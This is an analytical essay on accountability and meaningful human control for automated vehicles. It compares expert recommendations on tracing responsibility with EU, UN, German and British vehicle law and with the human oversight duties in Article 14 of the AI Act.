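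The report includes virtue because people can know their obligations and still be unable or unwilling to meet them. An engineer, for example, may fear for her job if she raises a concern. Recommendation 17 is therefore that companies should reward people who take responsibility, and that policymakers should adapt driver training and licences so that users are "aware, able and motivated" to do their part. The 2018 paper made much the same proposal about licences under the heading of tracing. Santoni de Sio notes that after one of Uber's road tests ended in a death in 2018, American accident investigators criticised the company for lacking a sufficient safety culture in its testing.

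To illustrate a gap in accountability, the experts imagine a driver whose car has an automated driving system. One company manufactured the system, another developed its digital components, and a third may have supplied machine learning. The system also learns from data that include the driving of many other people. Separate agencies handle standardisation, traffic regulation, and driver training and licensing. If the car does something strange, it may be unclear who can be expected to explain it. The experts compare this with the "problem of many hands" in large organisations.

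Everyone in this example could be competent and well-meaning. Suppose Z knows that its software has seen few snowy roads and says so in a technical file. Y passes the file to X, X assumes that drivers learn about snow in training, and L never sees the file. After a crash in the snow, each of them can describe its own contribution accurately, but D1 can only say that the car did not brake. Making the software easier to interpret would not help much here. The experts therefore ask not only for technical research on explainable AI but also for formal and informal forums where someone can ask such questions, and for people who know in advance that they may have to answer them.

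### Recommendations 18 and 19 compared with the 2018 definition

Recommendation 18 deals with accountability and Recommendation 19 with culpability. Both contain a version of the tracing condition.

| | 2018 definition | Recommendation 18 | Recommendation 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least one | At least one, whose choices help explain each action | At least one, "ideally more", for each organisation, network and technology |
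| Their place in the chain | Design or use | Design, control or use | Design, development, control, regulation or use |
| Knowledge | Understands, or could understand, the system's capabilities and its possible effects in the world | Some developers have appropriate technical competence | Has sufficient knowledge and expertise about the system |
| Moral awareness | Understands, or could understand, that others may justly judge them | Some developers know that others may demand an explanation | Has sufficient awareness of being open to moral and legal reactions |
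| Power | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Has sufficient power |

Under Recommendation 18, a vehicle's actions need not each be causally traceable to an individual human action, but each should be explainable "via reference to the choices and actions of at least one human person".

The concession gives up nothing that the 2018 definition required, because that definition traces a system's behaviour to somebody's understanding and never required a causal chain from each swerve to a particular line of code. The replacement is weaker than the 2018 definition, though. Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist at dusk because an engineer chose training images taken mostly at noon. Under the replacement, investigators can explain the failure by her choice, even if she never thought about dusk or about answering for a crash. Under the 2018 definition, they would also have to find somebody who was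 in a position to know.

Another sentence in the recommendation partly addresses this problem by saying that companies should train "(some of) the people developing these systems" to have both technical competence and moral awareness of their role. This places both demands on the same people, as tracing requires. But the sentence covers only developers, and they need only expect requests for an explanation, whereas the 2018 definition concerns moral reactions in general, including blame. Nothing ensures, either, that the person whose choice explains the crash has had the training.

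The endnote here is slightly puzzling because it cites Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, which is mainly about making the *tracking* condition usable in the design of cars with an automated mode. The recommendation leaves that subject aside and takes up the part of the theory about people.

Recommendation 19 is much closer to the original. It keeps the technical demand and the moral demand, and it places them on one person. In some respects it is stricter:

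- The person must actually *have* the knowledge and awareness. The 2018 definition accepts someone who is merely in a position to acquire them.
- Every company, organisation, network and technology needs such a person, so X, Y and Z could not all point to one well-informed engineer at Z.
- The person needs power as well as knowledge. The 2018 paper hoped for people able to prevent accidents, but did not write this into the condition.

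It is looser in another respect, because expertise "about the system" may not include the system's effects in the world, which the 2018 definition expressly mentions. An engineer who knows that the shuttle's cameras fail in low sun has expertise about the system even if she does not know that the route passes a school.

The experts also specified who should ensure that a suitable person exists, which the 2018 definition does not do. Under Recommendation 19, policymakers, manufacturers and operators should supply the knowledge and skills, create a clear chain of responsibility inside their organisations, and choose technology that fits the people who will have to answer for it. They should not deploy technology that does not fit those people. The shuttle would therefore not run until somebody knew about the low sun, knew that they would answer for it, and could do something about it. The supervisor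 could become that person, but only if the company also fixed his delayed video.

This last rule has some practical force because of machine learning. Under the recommendation, a company cannot excuse itself by arguing that no one can have "sufficient" knowledge of an opaque system. Opacity is instead a reason to redesign the technology or keep it off the road.

### Scapegoats

The danger in making sure that somebody is open to blame is that a company could appoint a safety officer whose real function is to take it. The experts call this scapegoating, which they define as holding people culpable when they never had "a fair capacity and opportunity to avoid wrongdoing". Their two examples are blaming the user for a crash after the car handed over control in a split second, and blaming an individual developer for a choice that was ultimately the employer's.

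They treat scapegoating and impunity as opposite failures that can reinforce each other. When a machine does harm and nobody seems to be at fault, people feel helpless, which may make them want to find someone to punish. The remedy is to connect blame with real control before harm occurs. People in the network should know how far they could be blamed and have a fair chance to acquire the knowledge, skills and motivation to avoid mistakes. The power clause matters here too, because without it the safety officer might know everything about the vehicle and still be unable to stop its release.

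The 2018 ethics group asked whether humans would become "moral crumple zones" but did not propose a rule to prevent it. Bonnefon and colleagues come closer to proposing one. They apply the same idea to ordinary users, who should bear some moral and legal responsibility for obvious misuse only to the extent that they had sufficient capacity and a fair opportunity to use the system safely. A warning in the manual would presumably not be enough if most drivers cannot follow it in practice.

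### How much of tracking remains

None of the twenty recommendations contains a general requirement that a vehicle respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, but several of the road safety recommendations deal with parts of it.

Recommendation 2 is that manufacturers should design for human limits. People will use automated functions unsafely, whether they mean to or not, so interfaces should allow for inattention, tiredness and mental overload, and give clear and timely guidance when the driver has to take over. In one simulator study the experts cite, the system failed just before a curve, leaving drivers two seconds to react, and none of them kept the car on the road. In other simulator studies, professional truck drivers in electronically linked convoys did well when they got timely prompts to take over in non-critical situations.

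Santoni de Sio connects this with meaningful human control. He argues that the drivers in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 lacked such control, even though they sat in the driver's seat, because the vehicles responded less to the drivers' intentions than to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had put the vehicles on the road. This is a reasonable application of tracking, but Recommendation 2 covers only the connection between driver and car. A car with an excellent interface may still fail to detect a child, and it will not request help if it does not register the failure.

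Recommendation 4 addresses the reasons more directly because it treats traffic rules as a means to safety. In their first sketch, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had proposed that an automated vehicle should always obey the public traffic rules. The 2020 experts accept that obeying a rule can sometimes conflict with a broader ethical principle, for example when a car could let an emergency vehicle through by mounting the kerb. In such cases, they write, lawmakers can change the rule, the car can hand the decision to a human, or the car can break the rule if it can explain why. The courts would then decide whether breaking the rule was justified, which it never is for comfort or efficiency.

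The report attaches conditions to the option of involving a human, which the 2019 guidelines did not do for their three modes of oversight. The operator may sit in the vehicle or in a remote centre, but must have enough time and information to decide responsibly. Operators should never receive tasks that humans are unsuited to or that they have not been trained for. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on would not meet these conditions.

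A car that breaks a rule to serve the rule's purpose tracks a reason. Santoni de Sio says that each option, if people design it well, puts the vehicle under the meaningful control of a different party: the operator, the lawmaker and through them the citizens, or whoever sets the principles by which the car decides. He adds that the car should decide for itself only if its decision would "demonstrably" follow the principles of a responsible human. Recommendation 4 is more cautious about letting the car decide, because it calls for research into whether a machine can weigh norms against each other at all. It is less strict about proof, because it calls for an explanation after the event. It does not help with the school street, where driving at 30 is legal but still too fast.

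Recommendation 5 is more useful there. The experts propose comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with the time that category spends on the road. If cyclists, for example, suffer far more than their share, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the risk to cyclists. The vehicles might slow down when they detect cyclists or leave them more room, as long as the total harm to other road users does not rise. The same could apply to wheelchair users, people with impaired sight and young children, whose movements are hard to predict. The experts insist that this would not value cyclists' safety more than anyone else's, because the aim is to give cyclists the protection that others already have.

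This is close to a tracking requirement for one important class of reasons, because the vehicle is expected to behave differently in response to a morally relevant fact, the presence of a vulnerable person. There must also be evidence that the vehicle can detect these people and respond to them reliably. But policymakers only "may" impose the requirement, and only after research and public debate. The measure of success is also statistical, so a manufacturer might improve the figures for children with a timed slowdown like the shuttle's, and the experts do not specifically ask for tests that would expose this.

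Recommendation 6 applies the same thinking to dilemmas, where a vehicle will inevitably harm someone and its behaviour determines whom. The experts doubt that anyone can pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma, and they think it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose a particular individual to hit. Instead of listing the right outcomes, they would accept a vehicle's behaviour by default if it followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This fits the Delft account, which looks for control before the final moment. But if the behaviour emerges "organically" from the distribution of risk, nobody has to predict or demonstrate it in advance.

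The report falls furthest short on proof. Recommendation 1 does require evidence for each new model or update, so a good average across a fleet is not enough. The experts warn against comparing automated cars on sunny motorways with human drivers in all weathers, or new cars full of safety equipment with old ones. Because crashes are rare and poorly recorded, they expect that conclusive casualty statistics may take decades, and they want data on near-collisions and on individual functions such as recognising traffic lights. All this evidence would show how often things go wrong, and some of it would help explain why, but it would not show how a vehicle would have behaved if the facts had been different.

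In their discussion of Recommendation 14, on opaque algorithms, the experts endorse a suitable tool, the counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to be different for a system to produce a different result. Such explanations closely resemble the conditional statements that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Nozick. A counterfactual explanation of the shuttle's behaviour would have shown that its speed depended on the hour and not on the presence of children. But the experts recommend these explanations for investigating a vehicle's past behaviour, and do not make them a condition for allowing it on the road.

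The report touches on the tracking condition in several places but does not adopt it. It does improve on the 2018 definition by specifying whose reasons count: mainly those of the public, as expressed in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, with physical safety first. A user's wish to arrive sooner cannot justify breaking a traffic rule, and less congestion cannot make up for more injuries.

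### Criticisms and replies

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer transport, welcomed the report in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020) but wanted it to demand a higher level of safety. ETSC called for the highest standard, with automated vehicles at least as good as most safe drivers on the road today.

Under Recommendation 1, vehicles should at a minimum not increase physical harm compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. The experts left others to define that benchmark. Conventional driving includes people who speed, drink or fall asleep at the wheel. If the benchmark were an average of all drivers, a vehicle could meet it while making mistakes that a careful driver would not make.

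Santoni de Sio did not answer this point in 2021, though he quoted with approval the ETSC director's separate argument that the dream of automation distracts from affordable technology that could prevent crashes now. Two rules in the report partly meet the objection: no category of road user may be made worse off, and manufacturers must keep improving. Neither rule raises the starting point to the level of a careful driver, so ETSC's objection stands.

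A more philosophical objection to building values into technology at all is that people legitimately disagree about values, so it is unclear which ones engineers should build in. Santoni de Sio replies that a European agenda can start from the principles of the treaties and the Charter, which are uncontroversial. The list of principles may be uncontroversial, but the experts admit that the principles can conflict, and they refer such conflicts to public deliberation. This would give little help to a manufacturer that must decide now how much a full bus should slow down for one cyclist.

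A further, libertarian worry about Recommendation 2 is that engineers who make misuse impossible guide people's behaviour through design, when a legitimate authority ought to do so through public rules that people can choose to obey. Santoni de Sio takes this seriously for technology that steers people subtly, but finds it much less convincing against a device with one clear purpose, such as preventing drunk driving. He also doubts that being able to operate a machine one does not understand is a freedom "worth wanting", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

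Recommendation 19 has a different weakness as a basis for law. It calls for "sufficient" power, knowledge and moral awareness, but the experts do not say how an inspector would establish that a person has enough of each, or what should follow if a company has no such person. This was partly deliberate, because they believed that legislation alone cannot create a culture of responsibility and expected policymakers and companies to find the specific tools. Until someone did, a manufacturer could ignore the recommendation without breaking any rule.

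## What binding vehicle law requires of humans

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, does not apply directly to cars, buses or lorries. A separate body of law sets the technical rules for these vehicles, and each model needs type-approval, the official certification that it meets those rules, before anyone may sell it. Recommendations 18 and 19 of the 2020 expert report call for at least one informed and answerable person behind a vehicle's behaviour. If they have become binding anywhere, it would be in vehicle law.

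Lawmakers have largely reversed the report's emphasis on tracing over tracking. Vehicle law now requires a good deal of evidence about how a vehicle responds to its surroundings. But it mostly holds companies accountable and seldom requires any particular person to understand the machine, with Germany as the main exception.

### How the AI Act treats vehicles

The AI Act classifies an automated driving system as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU product laws and an independent body must assess that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for purposes such as convenience. The definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer can't avoid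 the high-risk classification by calling automated driving a convenience.

The high-risk label has little effect on vehicles because they are in Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Medical devices are in Section A, so their makers have to meet the Act's own requirements. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Article 14 and the Act's duties for businesses that use high-risk systems therefore do not apply.

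The 2026 Omnibus kept this exclusion, though some summaries suggest otherwise. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European intelligent transport partnership ERTICO, mistakenly gives vehicle safety components as an example of products whose high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets that date for Annex I as a whole, but under Article 2(2) of the AI Act most of the duties do not apply to products covered by Section B of that annex.

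Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts future rules on automated vehicles that concern AI safety components. The European Commission's *Article 109* reproduces the clause that adds this duty to the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces a matching clause for the EU's framework law on type-approval.

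"Taken into account" is weak wording. The Commission could consider Article 14, decide that a vehicle without a driver needs something different, and still comply. The Omnibus is stricter about machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. It obliges the Commission to write the relevant requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, but sets no such date for vehicles. A recital, which explains a law but is not binding, states only that the Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" those of the AI Act.

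The instruction is also new, having applied only since 27 July 2026. The European Commission adopted the latest amendment to the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on 3 March of that year, when it did not yet have to consider Article 14.

Under the new Article 60a, member states may let manufacturers test AI-enabled vehicles on public roads to check them against Articles 8 to 15, even though Article 14 will not bind the finished product. States that do so must apply most of the Act's conditions for real-world testing, including effective oversight by suitably qualified people with the necessary capacity, training and authority. This requirement comes close to the power and knowledge in Recommendation 19, though it does not mention moral awareness. The school shuttle would need such people during a trial under Article 60a, but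 the AI Act would stop requiring them once the shuttle was approved.

### The EU's rules on fully automated vehicles

The European Union's general safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, defines a fully automated vehicle as one built to move "autonomously without any driver supervision". Manufacturers must design all vehicles to minimise the risk of injury to occupants and to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the details for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, like the school shuttle, and cars that park themselves in a prepared car park. Member states still decide traffic rules and the licensing of local transport services.

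For now, these rules govern few vehicles. Under the 2022 scheme, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type in the Union each year. According to recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, the Commission is lifting this limit first for automated valet parking because systems ready for large-scale production already exist. Newer UN rules on steering and braking also allow these systems to fit into ordinary vehicle approval.

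According to the recitals to the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the assessment of a driving system "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to its use. The manufacturer must show through analysis, simulation and physical tests that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The approval authority examines this evidence and runs its own tests.

This comes close to requiring proof of responsiveness. In a scenario test, the tester can place a child between two parked cars, remove the child, and see whether the vehicle drives differently. This comparison would expose the shuttle's timed slowdown if somebody repeated it outside school hours. The 2020 experts endorsed such comparisons for investigating past behaviour. EU law now requires scenario evidence before approval, but it cannot guarantee that the chosen scenarios will include the relevant fact.

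EU law also requires the system to account for the public's reasons, not just the passengers'. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives. When some risk to life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people differently according to their personal characteristics, or give people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside. For the remaining risk, the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and, where available, the performance of competent and careful human drivers. The manufacturer therefore has some say in what counts as safe enough, although its reasoning needs the authority's acceptance.

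The rules on people are much less detailed. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, with processes, training and tools for managing safety throughout the automated driving system's life. It must also maintain communication between the departments responsible for different kinds of safety. These rules make it likely that somebody in the company understands the driving system, but they don't specify who.

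The regulation is more explicit about the assessor, an outsider who examines the manufacturer's evidence and must have the technical knowledge to do so. Recommendation 19 also covers people involved in regulation, so an assessor might meet it if she could prevent the shuttle's approval and saw herself as answerable for the shuttle. But the regulation does not require her to see her job that way.

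The regulation requires a human supervisor only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. This "remote intervention operator" can, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual for the owner, the transport company and any operators, setting out restrictions such as a lower speed or physical separation from other traffic. A good manual might warn, for example, that low winter sun makes the cameras miss small figures. Type-approval does not involve checking whether the remote operator has understood such warnings.

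### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation on driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation aims to set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations.

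UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice that the Secretary-General had received the draft on 28 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless enough participating states object within six months of the notice, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The EU's general safety regulation treats approval under the UN regulations listed in its annex as EU type-approval. If the EU adds No. 185 to that list, manufacturers will have another route to the European market.

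The World Forum built No. 185 around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a report of the forum's March 2026 session, available through GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative pointed out how much the drafts rely on safety management.

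For the tracking condition, a safety case can be better than a fixed list of tests. A system may pass many tests by relying on a shortcut, and the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves shows how easily software can learn one. To argue that a shuttle is safe near children, the manufacturer has to explain why the test results should also hold in untested conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this kind of claim from Nozick. However, a safety case covers only the conditions its writers think of, so it may look complete even if they overlook the low sun.

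The people who write a safety case also need to understand the system well enough to defend it, which supports half of tracing. But the duty to make the case falls on the manufacturer. An engineer who writes the chapter on cameras may assume that whoever signs the document is answerable for that chapter, while the signatory relies on the engineer.

Users have a smaller role in these rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a parallel global technical regulation builds partly on the UN's earlier guidelines on safety requirements and test methods. Under those guidelines, manufacturers have to make interaction between the system and its users safe through design and clear information. The draft regulation also requires vehicles to record data on the system's performance so that investigators can reconstruct its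 behaviour. National traffic law, rather than an approval rule of this kind, determines whether somebody on board counts as the driver.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany regulated driverless operation before the EU did. *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the German law firm Luther, explains that the law in force since 28 July 2021 allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. In place of the driver, a natural person must provide "technical supervision" and be able to intervene in an emergency. Of the four regimes, this one most clearly requires an individual human.

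The technical supervisor can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres, but the vehicle must be able to operate without constant monitoring. If a shuttle can pass a broken-down van only by crossing a solid white line, it must stop in the safest place it can find, because going on would break a traffic rule. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor instead orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain at a safe stop.

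German law comes close to the 2020 report's suggestion that a vehicle could hand such a conflict between a rule and its purpose to a human. The supervisor has to approve a manoeuvre only if the data allow him to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. He must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports on its condition, and contact the passengers when the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

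The law and its implementing ordinance spread the remaining duties:

- **The manufacturer** must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against cyberattacks, write an operating manual and declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. It must also offer training on how the system works and on the supervisor's tasks.
- **The owner** must maintain the vehicle and make sure that somebody carries out the technical supervision. In the 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles for the foreseeable future, so the owner will usually be an organisation.
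- **The supervisor** has to meet personal requirements. The ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, regulates them together with the supervisor's duties. As issued in 2022, it asked for a technical qualification as well as a driving licence.

A public authority must also approve the operating area. When the town applied to use the school street, an official would have a reason to ask about the children. The vehicle itself must obey traffic rules and have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority, again without weighing people by personal characteristics.

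Of the four regimes, German law comes closest to Recommendation 19, because it requires one person, the supervisor, to have technical knowledge, personal duties and the power to stop the vehicle. Supervisors know that they may have to answer for how they do their job. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service discusses the supervisor under a heading that uses the term "new subject of liability", alongside the owner's strict liability.

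The weak point is that most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. If the cameras miss a child in low sun, the shuttle does not detect a problem and sends no signal. The supervisor could switch it off, but he has no particular duty to be watching at that moment. It would be hard to blame him for the crash, because he is answerable for how he responds to the vehicle's messages, and the failure happened before there was one.

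Training that covered the low sun could change this, because the supervisor would know in advance when not to trust the cameras and could insist that the shuttle stay off the school street on winter mornings. The law requires the manufacturer to offer training in how the system works, which might well cover this weakness, but it does not specifically require a list of situations in which the system fails without noticing. The requirements on data are more specific. In the committee version of the bill, the Bundestag required manufacturers to explain the privacy settings to owners precisely, clearly and in simple language.

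Periodic checks give a person another chance to discover problems the vehicle cannot report. The ordinance provides for a full inspection every 90 days and a test drive as part of an extended check before departure. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, calls the 90-day interval disproportionate and the physical test drive unnecessary, because modern vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. That argument is fair for worn brakes or a dead sensor, but less convincing for the cameras, which may be working as designed when they miss the child. A self-test would probably find nothing wrong, but somebody who rides along the school street on a bright January morning might notice the problem.

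German law treats cars that still have a driver differently. A person who activates a highly or fully automated function and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver, even while not steering, under a provision reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person who sits in the vehicle and is in a position to take control (the "user-in-charge") generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while its self-driving feature is engaged. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. The immunity protects them against one of the scapegoating cases in the 2020 report, where a user takes the blame for something they could not have prevented.

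The Act then gives an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must convince the government that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect problems and deal with them. The school shuttle would therefore have two companies responsible for it, and its supervisor would work for the operator.

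One part of the Act does deal with people inside these companies, by providing for the companies to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information they give to the authorities. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The nominated individual can be prosecuted as well as the company, which gives that person a strong personal reason to find out what the engineers know.

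Much of the scheme is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* notes that the Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024 and that the government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement of principles to go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

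The principles will guide the transport secretary in deciding whether a vehicle passes the "self-driving test". According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a vehicle passes if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard.

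Of the standards in the four regimes, the British one best answers the question of whose reasons count. On the school street, a careful driver would stay well below the speed limit with children at the kerb, and a court would expect a human to do so. The British standard extends that expectation to automated vehicles without requiring a specific rule for each situation. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes draft principles that treat anticipating hazards separately from obeying traffic rules, so obeying the limit would not be enough. The standard also addresses much of the road safety campaigners' objection to the 2020 report, which had left open whether the benchmark should include drunk and reckless drivers.

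But "a level of safety equivalent to" careful drivers can also be read statistically. A fleet might cause no more injuries than careful drivers would, because it never gets tired or looks at a phone, and still fail to detect children in low sun, a danger a careful driver would learn to watch for. The overall figures would not reveal this failure to respond to a morally relevant fact. Whether it is found will depend largely on whether the transport secretary asks for evidence about particular situations or accepts a total.

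The principles contribute little to tracing. Lewis Silkin explains that the drafters focused on the vehicle and its features because the self-driving test examines those. The assessment of a company's competence and the rules on information separately address the company's understanding of its own system.

### Naming a person and naming a company

The regimes divide up understanding and answerability in different ways.

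| Regime | Who must understand the system | Who answers for it | Standard for its driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer and the assessor | The manufacturer | Traffic rules and no unreasonable risk |
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | The manufacturer, which makes the safety case | The manufacturer | No unreasonable risk |
| German law of 2021 | The manufacturer, and the technical supervisor as far as his tasks require | The owner, the manufacturer, and the supervisor for his own tasks | Traffic rules, with human life as the highest priority |
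| British Act of 2024 | The authorised company and any licensed operator | Those companies, and a nominated individual for safety information | At least the safety of careful and competent drivers |

Naming a company makes sense because it can change the software, withdraw a whole fleet and compensate victims, while a supervisor on a shift cannot. So many people share responsibility for a driving system that singling out one of them may also be arbitrary. Naming the company avoids making a scapegoat of an individual developer and gives directors a financial reason to find out about dangers in time.

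It does not satisfy the tracing condition, though, which requires at least one *human* who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. One objection is that a company can know more than any of its employees. Its engineers know about the cameras, its route planners know about the school, and its safety director knows who will have to answer for an accident. If a court may combine what they know, the company understood the system and was answerable for it.

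Nobody in this company is in a position to act on the danger, because the engineer does not know about the school, the planner does not know about the sun, and the director knows about neither. The programmers and commanders had the same problem, except that here everyone has the same employer. Adding their knowledge together after a crash may justify making the company pay, but preventing the crash required somebody to have enough of that knowledge, and enough sense of responsibility, beforehand.

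A law that names a company can therefore satisfy tracing only if it also requires the company to have a suitable person in it. The British provision on nominated individuals goes some way towards this, but it concerns honesty towards the authorities. If the nominated individual truthfully reported that the shuttle's cameras perform less well in low sun, she would meet her legal duty even if she did not realise that one of the routes passes a school, and the shuttle would still be running.

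Naming a person does not solve the problem either. The German supervisor has real duties, but they cover a small part of what the shuttle does, and the manufacturer keeps much of the relevant knowledge. If a legislature made him responsible for all of the vehicle's driving without giving him that knowledge, it would make him the scapegoat that the experts warned about.

None of the four regimes turns Recommendation 19 into law, and there is no clear evidence that their drafters were trying to. The British Act grew out of a long review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. The German legislature had its own practical reasons for wanting a qualified person in the control room. Where the rules resemble the tracing condition, they don't seem to have been borrowed from it.

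The missing requirement would not be very difficult to write. A regulator could require the authorised company to name a person who approves each operating area. Before the first journey, the regulator could ask that person to explain in which conditions the vehicle may fail to detect a child and what they would do about it. The company would not get its permission if that person could not explain this or had no power to keep the vehicle off the street.

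## Article 14 of the AI Act: its wording and drafting

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. It covers many systems used to judge people, such as software that sorts job applications or identifies faces in a crowd, but it does not bind vehicle makers. It places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. It leaves part of the work to the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity.

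Article 14 only partly covers the two conditions. It calls for an overseer who can understand the system and override it. The ability to understand the system covers much of the first demand of tracing, but neither condition requires the power to override. The article does not require the system itself to respond to moral reasons, or anyone to know that they will have to answer for what the system does.

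### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026. The 2026 Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but did not change the article.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use. The word "can" means that a provider that sells a system with a good control screen has complied even if the customer assigns nobody to oversee it, because staffing is the deployer's duty under Article 26. Recital 73, which explains Article 14, describes the purpose a little more broadly, as enabling people to oversee how the system functions, make sure it is used as intended, and deal with its effects throughout its life.

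Paragraph 2 says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight is particularly important where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and robustness. The overseer therefore deals mainly with risks that design and testing have not removed. Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines allowed the opposite, with intensive testing making up for weak human supervision. Under Article 14, a human must instead make up for gaps in testing, which is difficult without knowing what those gaps are.

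Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, when technically feasible, or identify measures before the sale for the deployer to carry out. Either kind is enough. In a facial recognition system, a built-in measure might be a screen that hides matches below a certain level of confidence, and a measure for the deployer might be a rule that officers always compare the two photographs themselves. The provider has to identify the measure in both cases, and Griesel and Matschak note that a poor choice directly reduces the deployer's ability to oversee the system.

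Paragraph 4 contains most of the substance. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, partly in order to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
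- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available for this;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the other two what she can do. Some have clear precedents. Griesel and Matschak find (d) in the human-in-command mode of the 2019 guidelines, which included the choice not to use a system. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had proposed that people should be able to monitor a system in operation and correct or disable it in real time, as in (e). It had also suggested that some outputs should take effect only after a human has reviewed and validated them, but Article 14 contains no general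 rule of that kind.

Paragraph 5 sets a rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 adds that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that automatic records of the two checks could be enough.

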